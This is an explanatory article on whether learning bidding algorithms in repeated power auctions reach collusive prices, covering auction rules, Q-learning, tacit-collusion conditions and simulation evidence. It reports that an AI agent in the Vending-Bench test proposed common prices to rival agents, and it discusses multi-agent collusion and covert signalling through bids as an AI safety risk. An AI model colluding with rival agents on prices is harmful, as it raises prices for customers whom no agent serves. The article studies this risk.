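# Do independent learning bidders in repeated power auctions drift toward collusive outcomes?

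## Power auctions, learning bidders and the meaning of collusion

In wholesale electricity markets, power stations and, more recently, large batteries sell energy to retailers and industrial users that buy in bulk. Many of these markets are auctions in which sellers submit offers and a market operator accepts the cheapest combination that meets demand. The auction then repeats for the next day, hour or five minutes. Software now writes many of the offers, and some of it improves with experience.

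That raises the question of whether rival firms' bidding programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages or being instructed to cooperate. Economists have asked the same question about online shops and petrol stations. Electricity markets seem a likely place for this to happen. Megawatt-hours from different plants are identical, new plants take years to connect, customers barely respond to price in the short run, and the same sellers meet repeatedly. Staff research at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for Australia's main power market, lists all of these among the conditions that favour collusion, meaning cooperation between competitors to raise their profits. The ten largest generating companies in that market produced nearly 80% of its electricity in 2023.

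### How offers become a price

Suppose demand in one hour is 100 megawatts (MW). Seller A offers 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and seller B offers 60 MW at $50 per MWh. The operator ranks the offers from lowest to highest price, takes all 60 MW from A, and takes the remaining 40 MW from B, so B's offer is the last one accepted.

The pricing rule determines what the sellers receive. In a uniform-price auction, everyone receives the price of the last accepted offer, here 50. In a pay-as-bid, or discriminatory, auction, each seller receives the price it offered.

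| Seller | Sells | Receives under uniform pricing | Receives under pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 MWh | 60 × 50 = 3,000 | 60 × 20 = 1,200 |
| B | 40 MWh | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
| Total | 100 MWh | 5,000 | 3,200 |

Pay-as-bid looks 1,800 dollars cheaper, but only if A goes on offering at 20. A seller that expects B at 50 would offer at 49 and collect 2,940, and buyers would then pay 4,940 in all. Vanelli, Como and Fagnani (2025), in *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?*, put the difference between the rules in general form. Uniform revenue is the clearing price times the quantity sold. Pay-as-bid revenue is the same amount minus the area under the seller's supply curve up to that price, which for A is 60 MW times the 30 dollars between its offer and the clearing price. So under pay-as-bid every step of a seller's offer affects its revenue, whereas under uniform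 pricing only the quantity it sells at the clearing price counts. Day-ahead markets mostly use uniform pricing, while balancing and reserve markets often use pay-as-bid, and Vanelli and colleagues regard the choice between them as an open question. (A uniform price can also come from the first rejected offer, as *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) explains. In the example that changes nothing, since B's unsold 20 MW carry the same offer of 50.)

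Much of the evidence on bidding software comes from Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which runs a uniform-price auction in each of five regions every five minutes. Batteries can bid both to buy and to sell, according to the University of Queensland's *What is the National Electricity Market?*. Each seller submits a bid stack of ten price and quantity pairs. The seller sets the ten prices the night before and cannot change them, but can shift quantities between them almost until the operator runs the auction, which is called rebidding. In 2021 the NEM shortened its settlement period from 30 minutes to five, which raised the number of periods from 48 to 288 a day.

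The AEMC gives the usual argument that uniform pricing should produce honest offers. A generator that offers at the lowest price it would accept still earns the clearing price when that is higher, while one that asks for more risks sitting idle at a price it would have accepted. This argument holds for a seller too small to affect the price, but not for B, whose own offer sets the price.

### Caps, wires, contracts and reserves

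Price limits also affect what a bidder can gain. Most power auctions have a price cap. In Australia's National Electricity Market, the Australian Energy Market Commission set the cap at 23,200 Australian dollars per MWh for the year from July 2026. A second limit applies to the sum of prices over seven days, and roughly eight hours at the cap would reach it.

When a transmission line is full, no more cheap power can cross it to customers on the other side, and the sellers there face fewer rivals. Some markets therefore calculate a locational price for each point of the network, equal to the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there given the limits on the lines. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates learning generators in such a market.

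Generators also sell much of their output in advance through forward contracts. If B has sold its 40 MWh through a swap at 60 dollars per MWh, it receives that price whatever the auction price, so it gains nothing from pushing the auction price up. A cap contract has a similar effect when the auction price is above an agreed level. The AEMC expects contracts to weaken the motive to collude, though this effect fades over the years because persistently high auction prices raise the price of the next round of contracts.

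Reserve markets pay plants and batteries to stand ready to correct sudden imbalances on the grid. The NEM clears reserve and energy markets jointly, so *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) counts a battery's profit from both. Reserve auctions can also have the same structure as energy auctions. *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (2026) proves that clearing in a market for frequency containment reserve is equivalent to a uniform-price auction.

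### How a bidder learns

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with bookkeeping. A program takes an action, sees what it earns, and shifts towards actions that have paid well. The method that most of the economic literature builds on is Q-learning, mainly because it fits on one line and has few settings to argue about. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the rule in this form:

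Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [πₜ + δ max Qₜ(s′, a′)]

Here s is the bidder's situation, such as the prices in the last auction, and a is its action, in this case an offer. Qₜ(s, a) is its current estimate of the long-run profit from taking that action in that situation. The profit it has just earned is πₜ, and its new situation is s′. The "max" is the highest estimate among all the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to next period's profit relative to this period's. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far one new result moves the old estimate.

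Suppose a bidder can make a low offer or a high one, and the last price was high. In that situation it estimates the low offer at 1,000 and the high offer at 900, with α at 0.1 and the discount factor δ at 0.95. An estimate of 1,000 is then the value of earning 50 in every auction for ever. The bidder tries the high offer, earns 150, and the price stays high. Its new estimate for the high offer is 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × (150 + 0.95 × 1,000), or 920, which is still below the estimate for the low offer. If the low offer's estimate did not change, the bidder would need seven such results in total before the high offer's estimate exceeded it.

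The bidder tries the high offer because its programmer makes it explore. In the simplest scheme, it takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Calvano and colleagues let the random share shrink towards zero as learning goes on. Learning this way is slow. Even with just 15 prices to choose from and a memory of one round, each of their two simulated sellers had 3,375 separate estimates to refine, and with middling settings the pair took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. At the NEM's pace of 288 auctions a day, that would take about eight years, though prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could do part of the training in a simulator.

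### Independent learners and shared software

In computer science, an independent learner is one that improves its bids using only its own profits and public data. It shares no training, code or messages with its rivals, and its update rule treats them as part of the environment. Because the rivals are learning too, an offer that was profitable last month may not be profitable this month. The proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume an environment that follows fixed rules. When several learners bid in one market, no general result guarantees that their strategies will stabilize or establishes which strategies they would reach.

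Simulations often relax this independence to make learning steadier. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's experiments, the component that grades each of the four generators' choices during training may use information about the whole market. After training, each generator bids from its own private history. Engineers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Rival firms would have no such shared component, so high prices in this set-up are weaker evidence about independent learners than high prices from Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which shared nothing.

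Shared software is another way bidders can fail to be independent, and it is already in use. Battery owners typically set broad goals, such as their appetite for risk, and leave the bidding to an autobidder, software that constructs and submits the bid stack. According to Eschenbaum, two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, operate two-thirds of the NEM battery capacity whose provider is known. Two competing batteries that run the same code on the same forecast can raise their offers at the same moment although neither has learned anything about the other. This may harm customers as much as learned collusion would, but the cause is the common supplier, and making each algorithm learn differently would do little if the supplier's forecasts stayed the same.

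Not every autobidder is a learner in the Q-learning sense. According to the AEMC, Mosaic forecasts prices with machine learning and then calculates the best bids given those forecasts. Such a program learns about prices, but it may not learn how rivals will react to its own bids, which is the kind of learning that matters for tacit collusion.

### Three routes to a high price

In explicit collusion, unlike tacit collusion, competitors talk and agree to fix a price or divide up the customers. AI agents that can write messages can do this too. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that the language model Claude Opus 4.6, in a test called Vending-Bench, had proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that the coordination had worked. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts the case.

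In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects that undercutting now will cost it profit later, once the others respond. Game theory studies when such restraint is stable, while competition law determines whether it is illegal. Calvano and colleagues count a high price as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains it.

Unilateral market power is a single seller's ability to raise the price profitably, whatever its rivals do in later auctions. B has this power in the example if 20 and 50 are the true marginal costs of A and B (the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour) and the market has a price cap of 300. At a demand of 100 MW, A can supply only 60, so the operator has to buy 40 from B at any price up to the cap. B is therefore a pivotal seller, meaning that demand cannot be met without its capacity. If B offers at 300, it sells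 the same 40 MWh as before but earns 10,000 dollars above its costs instead of nothing. A now receives 300 for power that costs it 20 and has no reason to change its offer. Neither seller needs to remember earlier auctions for this to happen.

Now suppose demand falls to 50 MW, which either seller could meet alone. If the price is 200 and the two share the sales, that simple kind of market power can't explain it, since either could offer at 199 and double its volume. Tacit collusion would explain the restraint, but so would a failure to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners restricted output most when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Under those conditions, a threat of later punishment can't influence their choices.

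An observer who sees only prices can't tell these cases apart. Network constraints helped push the New South Wales price to the cap then in force, as Energy-Storage.news reported in *New South Wales electricity prices hit AU$20,300/MWh cap*. Batteries add to the difficulty because a battery's marginal cost is the value of the later sale it gives up. An operator who expects a price of 300 at seven o'clock may sensibly ask for nearly 300 at five, which looks like withholding but is ordinary storage. The ambiguity remains in simulations, even when every cost is known. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou examined three high-price cases, found signs of punishment for undercutting in two, and attributed the third to market power created by the network.

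### Competitive compared with what?

To call a price too high one needs a benchmark, and studies of power auctions use two that can lie far apart. One is the price that would result if every seller offered at its marginal cost. The other is the price in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot auction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no bidder gains by changing only its own, and "one-shot" means that the auction takes place once, so that nobody has a future to protect. For A and B, with the cap at 300, the benchmarks are these:

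| Demand | Price if all offer at marginal cost | One-shot Nash price | Price with highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| 50 MW | 20 | just under 50 | 300 |

At 100 MW, the one-shot Nash price is six times the marginal-cost price, and collusion could not raise it. At 50 MW, A slightly undercuts B's cost and earns a substantial margin, also without collusion.

A markup over marginal cost therefore includes every kind of market power. Comparing profits with those in the one-shot Nash equilibrium isolates what repetition, or bad learning, has added. Calvano and colleagues express this comparison as a profit gain, Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and πᴹ the profit under full collusion. A Δ of zero means the outcome is competitive, and one means it is perfectly collusive.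 In the 50 MW case with a price of 200 and sales split evenly, the two sellers together earn 8,250, against 1,500 in the one-shot equilibrium and 14,000 at most, so Δ is 0.54. The markup over the marginal-cost price is 900% here, but it would be close to 150% even in the one-shot equilibrium.

The Nash benchmark is better for detecting collusion, but computing it may be infeasible in a realistic network with many sellers and line limits. This is why Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measure their markups against marginal-cost bidding and then run separate tests of behaviour. The meaning of "supracompetitive" therefore depends on the benchmark. Strictly, it means a price above the one-shot Nash level, and using it for any price above marginal cost is a much weaker claim.

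### Why AI safety researchers study markets

Collusion between algorithms also interests people who work on the risks of advanced AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the main statement of their view. It sorts the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion differs from the other two because the systems do cooperate, but where society wanted them to compete, and markets are the report's standard example. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn that systems can collude without any developer intending it, because they may learn that collusion is profitable.

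Most AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or firm it works for. A bidding program that learns to sustain high prices is aligned in this sense, because it earns the profit the generator wanted. Unless the generator worries about the regulator, it has no reason to correct the program. The harm falls on electricity customers, whom none of the bidding programs work for. Examining one bidder at a time may not reveal this harm, since the high price depends on how the bidders respond to each other.

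Hammond and colleagues argue under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough" that even capable, well-aligned agents can produce disastrous results together, and they call for more work on making AI systems cooperate. In power auctions, however, customers would prefer bidders that cannot cooperate. Hammond and colleagues also concede that most research on AI collusion so far is either speculative or limited to simple settings. They doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for agents whose communication looks nothing like human talk. For example, if a bidder in an auction with ten price bands places an offer in a band where it will never sell, the offer could be an accident, an experiment or a message to other bidders.

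## What game theory predicts for repeated power auctions

### The condition for tacit collusion

A seller that undercuts a high price earns more today and, if its rivals respond, less afterwards. Tacit collusion can last only if the later loss is at least as large as today's gain, and this has to be true for every seller. Let C be a seller's profit per auction while everyone keeps the price high, D its profit in the one auction in which it undercuts, and P its profit per auction during the punishment that follows. A profit earned in every auction for ever is worth that profit divided by 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. The seller therefore keeps its offer high if

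C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

As an example, two 100 MW power stations, each with a marginal cost of $20 per MWh, compete in an hourly auction with demand of 100 MW and a price cap of $100 per MWh. If both offer at the cap and split the sales, each sells 50 MWh at a margin of $80 and earns $4,000 an hour. If one station lowers its offer to $99, it sells all 100 MWh and earns $7,900 that hour, under either uniform or pay-as-bid pricing. If both then offer at cost forever, each earns nothing. Neither station therefore gains by undercutting if the hourly discount factor is at least 3,900/7,900, or about 0.49.

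Undercutting by a cent instead of a dollar moves the threshold to 0.50. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, derives the same threshold for any two sellers with the same product and cost. The threat also has to be credible, meaning that sellers would want to carry it out when the time came. Offering at cost is credible here because it is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot auction. While one station offers at 20, the other gains nothing by offering anything else.

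A power company would easily exceed a threshold of 0.49. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the discount factor between two five-minute auctions in the NEM is about 0.999999. Even if punishment came a year later, the relevant discount factor would be 0.91. Financial impatience therefore doesn't keep power prices down. In a bidding program, however, the programmer chooses the discount factor and can set it as low as zero.

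### Smaller stations and a price at the cap

If each station's capacity is cut to 60 MW and nothing else changes, the operator needs at least 40 MW from each, so both are pivotal sellers.

Under uniform pricing, suppose that one station offers at the cap and the other at cost. The offer at the cap sets the price. The station that offered at cost sells its full 60 MWh at 100 and earns 4,800, the most it could possibly earn. The other sells 40 MWh and earns 3,200. If it offered anything between 20 and 100 it would still sell 40 MWh, only at a lower price. If it went below 20 it would sell 60 MWh, but its rival's offer of 20 would then set the price and it would earn nothing. Neither station gains by changing its offer, so this is a one-shot Nash equilibrium. Buyers pay what a cartel would charge, and nobody has colluded. (The low offer doesn't have to be as low as cost. Anything up to 73.33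 works, because selling 60 MWh at that price would earn the high bidder the same 3,200 that it already has.)

The same pair of offers is not stable under pay-as-bid, because the station offering at 20 would receive only 20. If both stations offer at the cap, each earns 4,000, but a station that undercuts to 99 sells 60 MWh and earns 4,740. No pair of fixed offers is stable. In the one-shot equilibrium, both stations randomise their offers between 73.33 and 100, each earns 3,200 on average, and buyers pay an average of 84. To hold the price at 100, the stations need the threat of later punishment. With C at 4,000, D at 4,740 and P at 3,200, the threshold is 740/1,540, or 0.48. The lower capacity reduces both the gain from undercutting and the severity of the punishment, so the threshold barely changes.

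Besides the equilibrium at the cap, uniform pricing has one in which both stations randomise, and the average price there is also 84. The one-shot Nash benchmark for this market is therefore either 84 or 100. A steady price of 100 would count as supracompetitive against a benchmark of 84, but as ordinary market power against a benchmark of 100.

### Bid stacks as supply curves

Real sellers offer a stack of prices, not a single one. Eschenbaum describes supply-function competition as the standard framework for strategic offers in uniform-price power auctions. In this framework, which goes back to Klemperer and Meyer (1989), each seller chooses a curve of prices and quantities that must work for many possible levels of demand.

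The logic is simple enough to do by hand. If a seller shifts its curve so that the price rises by one dollar, it gains a dollar on everything it still sells, and it loses its margin on the sales that rivals take over. At the seller's best price the two effects cancel out, which gives

p − c = q / s.

Here p is the price, c the seller's marginal cost and q its sales, while s is the extra quantity that rivals offer when the price rises by one dollar. (If buyers cut their use as the price rises, that reduction is added to s.)

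Consider again the example of two 100 MW stations facing demand of 100 MW. If each station offers 5 MW for every dollar by which the price exceeds $20, the auction clears at $30, and the markup of 10 equals 50/5, as the formula requires. If each offers only 1 MW per dollar, the auction clears at $70, and the markup of 50 equals 50/1. Both outcomes are one-shot Nash equilibria, as are all those in between. When each station offered a single price instead, one-shot competition drove the price down to $20. A price of $70 in this market can therefore arise without memory, threats or restraint.

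How far this applies to a stack of ten bands is a matter of judgement. When a rival's offers form steps, a seller can capture a whole step with a tiny price cut, which brings back the undercutting that smooth curves rule out. At the least, the smooth model is a warning that one-shot competition can produce a wide range of prices.

### Fabra's comparison of the pricing rules

Regulators in England and Wales switched from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid because they believed uniform auctions were easier to manipulate, and they expected prices to fall. Fabra (2003), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, worked out how the change would affect collusion by modelling an auction that repeats forever, whereas earlier comparisons had covered one-off auctions.

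The model has two firms with equal capacity and equal constant costs, set to zero for convenience. Each offers its whole capacity at one price. They share a discount factor and know everything about the market except each other's current offer. After each auction the operator announces the price, but not the offers or how much each firm sold. Demand falls as the price rises. Fabra points out that this assumption works against her conclusion. With fixed demand, as in the 60 MW case, uniform pricing can already produce the monopoly outcome in a single auction.

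The harshest credible punishment is the same under pay-as-bid and uniform pricing: the profit a firm can always secure by serving the demand its rival lacks the capacity to meet. The rules differ in how much a firm gains by cheating. Under pay-as-bid, colluding firms can do no better than to make equal offers. Under uniform pricing, they do better with unequal offers whenever one firm is too small to serve the market at the collusive price. One firm makes a high offer, and the other makes an offer so low that undercutting it is pointless. The low offer loses no revenue because both firms receive the high price. The firms swap roles in the next auction.

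For example, suppose buyers take 100 MW at a price of zero and 1 MW less for every dollar the price rises. Production costs nothing, and each firm can produce up to 40 MW. The firms' joint profit is highest at a price of $50, where buyers take 50 MW.

| | Pay-as-bid, equal offers | Uniform price, rotating offers |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the firm tempted to cheat | 1,250 | 500, then 2,000 at the next auction |
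| Its profit if it cheats | just under 2,000 | 900 |
| Profit per auction under punishment | 900 | 900 |
| Lowest discount factor that sustains the price | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Under uniform pricing, only the high bidder has an incentive to cheat. It sells only 10 MWh, and its best deviation is to cut its offer to 30, sell 30 MWh and earn 900. This is a gain of 400, compared with 750 from cheating under pay-as-bid, and the high bidder would also lose its turn as the low bidder. With a discount factor between 0.36 and 0.68, the monopoly price is therefore sustainable under uniform pricing but not under pay-as-bid.

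Fabra proves more generally that the highest profit firms can sustain is never lower under uniform pricing than under pay-as-bid. It is strictly higher only if a single firm could not meet all the demand at a price equal to marginal cost and the firms are too impatient to sustain monopoly profits under pay-as-bid. The ranking also holds when firms offer several blocks at different prices, and when demand varies at random but firms see it before they bid. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* finds the same ranking for any number of identical sellers that choose quantities as well as prices, though the sellers may have to withhold capacity to sustain collusion.

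A discount factor of 0.999999 is far above both thresholds in the table, so firms that patient could sustain the monopoly price under either rule. Fabra's ranking therefore matters in practice only where the bidders are programs with a low discount factor, or where something else, such as many sellers or poor information, makes the condition for collusion hard to meet.

### The claim that pay-as-bid invites collusion

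Staff at the AEMC, Australia's energy market rule-maker, take the opposite view in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. They argue that uniform pricing in the National Electricity Market reduces the risk of collusion, because competitors under pay-as-bid pricing have a stronger incentive to collude in order to judge each other's probable bids. They credit this point to Goldstein's *The Friedman Proposal for Auctioning Treasury Bills* (1962).

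Milton Friedman proposed that the US Treasury sell government debt at a uniform price instead of using pay-as-bid auctions. *Uniform-Price Auctions*, a mid-1990s US Treasury study by Malvey, Archibald and Flynn, summarises the reasoning. Under pay-as-bid, bidders profit from knowing where the auction will clear, and specialist dealers know this better than anyone else. Outsiders stay away for fear of overpaying, and the dealers have a strong incentive to collude. Similarly, in a pay-as-bid power auction, a wind farm can profit from knowing its rivals' offers, whereas under uniform pricing it can simply offer at cost.

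The two arguments rest on different assumptions. Friedman's bidders are uncertain about the market, many of them are small, and the pricing rule affects how many take part. They are tempted to collude explicitly by exchanging information. Fabra's two firms are large, their number is fixed, and they would learn little by talking because they already know each other's costs and capacity. She asks whether they can sustain a high price when each is tempted to undercut it. Both arguments could well hold, with pay-as-bid pricing giving firms more reason to talk and uniform pricing making it easier to keep prices high without communicating.

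*How to Sell Debt (But Not Money)* (2026) supports Friedman's argument about participation. It proves that poorly informed bidders stay out of pay-as-bid auctions if entering costs even a little, whereas some of them can enter uniform-price auctions at a profit. The proof assumes that each unit is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. This is reasonable for Treasury bills, which buyers can resell, but the owner of a gas plant knows its fuel cost. Companies also don't decide to build power stations based on how easy it is to bid in one week's auction. The auction theorist Klemperer (2002) disagrees with Friedman, calling uniform-price auctions "very vulnerable to collusion" and very likely to deter entry.

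Evidence from debt auctions is mixed. Mexico moved its Treasury bill auctions from pay-as-bid to uniform pricing in 1990. According to a study that Malvey and colleagues cite, participants openly acknowledged at the time that the six largest bidders colluded. Bidders' profits fell after the change, as Friedman would have expected, but Mexico also opened the market that December to foreign investors, who bid very aggressively. In the laboratory experiments in *Collusion in Uniform-Price Auctions* (Goswami, Noe and Rebello, 1995), talking beforehand helped bidders reach collusive outcomes under uniform pricing but not under pay-as-bid.

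Fabra's assumptions are much closer to the facts for a power auction with a few large sellers that do not communicate, and the AEMC's sentence is too general. Friedman's argument still partly applies to learning programs, because they start out knowing nothing about where the auction will clear, and that ignorance costs them more under pay-as-bid.

### What makes the condition easier or harder to meet

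The table below starts from the earlier example of two 100 MW stations and changes one thing at a time. It treats undercutting as a negligible price cut, so the starting point is 0.50. Every row except the last uses formulas from Ivaldi and colleagues.

| Change | Lowest discount factor that sustains the cap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Three identical sellers | 0.67 |
| Ten identical sellers | 0.90 |
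| One seller's cost is 40 instead of 20 | 0.67 |
| Demand is 50 or 100 MW, at random | 0.57 |
| One auction in five has no demand, and sellers see only their own sales | 0.63 |
| Swaps cover 40 of each seller's 50 MWh | 0.83 |

**Number of sellers.** With n identical sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. It rises with n because each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit but could still capture the whole market by undercutting. A larger group also has more trouble agreeing on a common price, though Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists have written little about this.

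**Cost differences.** A price war is a weak threat to a station with a cost of 20 when its rival's cost is 40, because the cheaper station can offer just below 40, serve the entire market and earn 2,000 per auction. The sellers can reduce this problem by giving the cheaper station 57% of the sales, which lowers the threshold to 0.57. If the rival's cost were above 60, the cheaper station would prefer a price war to an equal split. Unequal capacity has a similar effect, because the larger seller gains more by undercutting and the smaller one can do less to punish it.

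**Uncertain demand.** If one seller could serve peak demand alone, collusion is harder to sustain when demand is unusually high, because undercutting gains more while the punishment falls in auctions with average demand. Predictable cycles, such as the daily one in electricity demand, make collusion harder still, because the punishment for undercutting at the peak comes when demand is lower. The result reverses when capacity is tight. With two 60 MW stations, a seller that undercuts the cap gains 2,000 when demand is 50 MW, 800 when it is 100 MW, and nothing at 120 MW, when both stations run at full capacity anyway. The temptation to undercut is then weakest at the peak.

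**Imperfect observation.** A seller that sells nothing may have been undercut by a cheat or may have been unlucky. Sellers can't excuse losses as bad luck, because cheats would then go unpunished. Ivaldi and colleagues, adapting a model by Green and Porter, show that sellers have to start a price war after every such loss, continue it just long enough to deter cheating, and then return to the high price. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even though nobody has cheated. If bad luck causes such losses in more than half of the auctions, no punishment is enough to deter cheating.

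A power station's sales may drop because the wind picked up or a transmission line reached capacity, not because a rival undercut it, but public data can help sellers tell the difference. The AEMC reports that software firms now analyse the NEM's published network data in enough detail that a seller can virtually see its competitors' dispatch targets for the rest of the day. Even very sparse information may be enough for patient sellers. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* considers bidders who learn who won earlier auctions but never see the bids. This limits what impatient bidders can achieve without communicating, but sufficiently patient ones can overcome constraints of this kind.

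Frequent auctions let bidders punish cheating sooner. If the two stations met only in every second period, the threshold on the discount factor per period would rise from 0.50 to 0.71. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this reason, since fewer, larger auctions make cheating more profitable and retaliation slower. Frequency matters because it affects how soon a rival can respond. A NEM seller can start a price war within minutes by rebidding. A learning program may punish much more slowly if it needs hundreds of auctions to learn that its old offers are no longer profitable.

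**Forward contracts.** A station that has sold 40 of its 50 MWh through swaps benefits from a high auction price on only 10 MWh. Keeping the price at the cap earns it 800 per auction, on top of contract income that does not depend on the auction. Undercutting still brings 50 MWh of extra sales and is worth 4,800. The threshold discount factor is therefore 4,000/4,800, or 0.83. With swaps on all 50 MWh, the station would gain nothing from the high price, and no discount factor would be high enough to sustain it.

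This calculation treats the contract price as fixed. If contracts were renewed before every auction at the price buyers expected, a price war would eliminate the contract income too, and the threshold would return to 0.50. Real contracts run for months or years, so their effect falls between these two cases and weakens as sellers look further ahead. The AEMC adds that higher contract prices could discourage buyers from signing new contracts, which would leave more of the sellers' output exposed to the auction price.

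### Whether sellers would get there

Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. With a discount factor above one half, the two 100 MW stations can sustain any price from 20 to 100, and 20 remains an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not predict which one will emerge. The condition applies to sellers that already expect undercutting to bring punishment. The theory does not explain how they might come to expect this without communicating.

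For learning programs this gap is wide, and the two worked cases suggest that it is wider in some markets than in others. Suppose both stations start by offering 20. With 60 MW each and uniform pricing, a program that tries an offer of 100 earns 3,200 at once, whatever its rival does next, so it can learn from the result without any memory. With 100 MW each, a program that tries the same offer sells nothing, and the attempt looks like a mistake. In that case a high price is profitable only if both programs try it together, and it lasts only if each then undercuts, earns less as a result, and connects the loss with what it did an auction or more earlier. Fabra's rotation requires even more, since each program has to give up the better-paid role at every other auction and count on its rival to do the same next time.

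## Pricing experiments with learning algorithms and the causes of high prices

Theory allows high prices but doesn't settle whether learning programs would reach them. Most experiments on this question simulate shops rather than power stations. In each round, every seller posts a price, customers respond, and the programs observe their profits before posting again. These markets differ greatly from power auctions because they have no operator, bid stack or price cap. But the researchers know every cost and the whole demand curve, so they can calculate the one-shot Nash price exactly. They can also inspect what each program has learned. They have found four different causes of high prices, of which only learned punishment is tacit collusion in the strict sense.

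### The Q-learning experiments

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms, each with a marginal cost of 1, sell similar but not identical products. Demand follows a logit model, so a firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers, either to its rival or because they stop buying. The one-shot Nash price is 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.93. Each firm chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and the discount factor is 0.95.

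Both programs start by pricing at random. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. They counted a session as settled once neither program had changed its estimate of the best price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, some after about 400,000 rounds and others, with more exploration, after several million. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90, where 1 is full collusion. At the settings they examined most closely, it was 0.85, or about 44% more profit than in the Nash equilibrium.

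They then changed one feature at a time:

| Change | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Identical products, the case closest to electricity, reduce the gain only a little. Random entry and exit reduces it more, and is common in power markets because plants break down. In the simulation, the seller stayed in or out for 1,000 rounds on average, or 10,000 in a second version; 1,000 five-minute auctions last about three and a half days. Fewer than 10% of those sessions ended in an equilibrium. The gain also falls with more sellers, but this is partly an artefact of the exploration schedule, which stayed the same even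 though each of four sellers has over 750,000 estimates to refine, compared with 3,375 when there are two. With more exploration, three sellers reached a gain of about 0.75.

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) had Q-learners take turns setting prices, each choosing its price while its rival's stayed fixed. With few prices to choose from, the programs converged on collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly fell into asymmetric price cycles, though prices stayed above the competitive level. High prices therefore don't depend on simultaneous moves, but having more prices to choose from seems to make it harder for the programs to settle on one.

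### Learned punishment

To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both programs continue. In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. That is still above the Nash price. In most cases, prices returned to their original level after five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both firms went below the forced price in the next round, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their original level.

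This threat can develop from the Q-learning rule in small steps, without anyone programming it. A program whose rival has just undercut it learns by trial and error that a low price then earns more than a high one, so its estimate for the low price in that situation rises. The rival's estimate for undercutting includes the discounted value of the situation that follows, which is now a price war, so that estimate falls until it is below the estimate for the high price. Calvano and colleagues never saw a permanent price war. They suggest this is because, while the programs are still experimenting, one of them would soon start such a war by accident and both would be stuck in it.

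Two control experiments fit this account. In the first, the programs had no memory and so could not punish. They earned only slightly more than rounding prices to a 15-step list would explain. In the second, the discount factor was 0.35 and the profit gain was 0.16, of which rounding could account for 0.12.

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows that the forced price cut is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks. Its example is a market with only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. Suppose both sellers charge the high price, except after a round in which only seller 1 undercut, when both charge the low price. If seller 1 is forced to undercut, the familiar pattern appears: prices are low for one round and then recover, and seller 1 ends up worse off. But seller 2 could undercut in every round without being punished, so these strategies are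 not an equilibrium. The price is high only because seller 2 has missed this opportunity.

Den Boer and colleagues then ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in the two-price market, which has three equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the low price. In another, both charge the high price until one undercuts, and then both charge the low price permanently. In the third, called "win-stay, lose-shift", each seller charges the high price after any round in which the two prices matched, and the low price otherwise. Of the 1,000 pairs, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% in the equilibrium with permanent punishment and 3.6% in the one with low prices throughout. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Both sellers nevertheless charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing was not sustained by a working threat of punishment.

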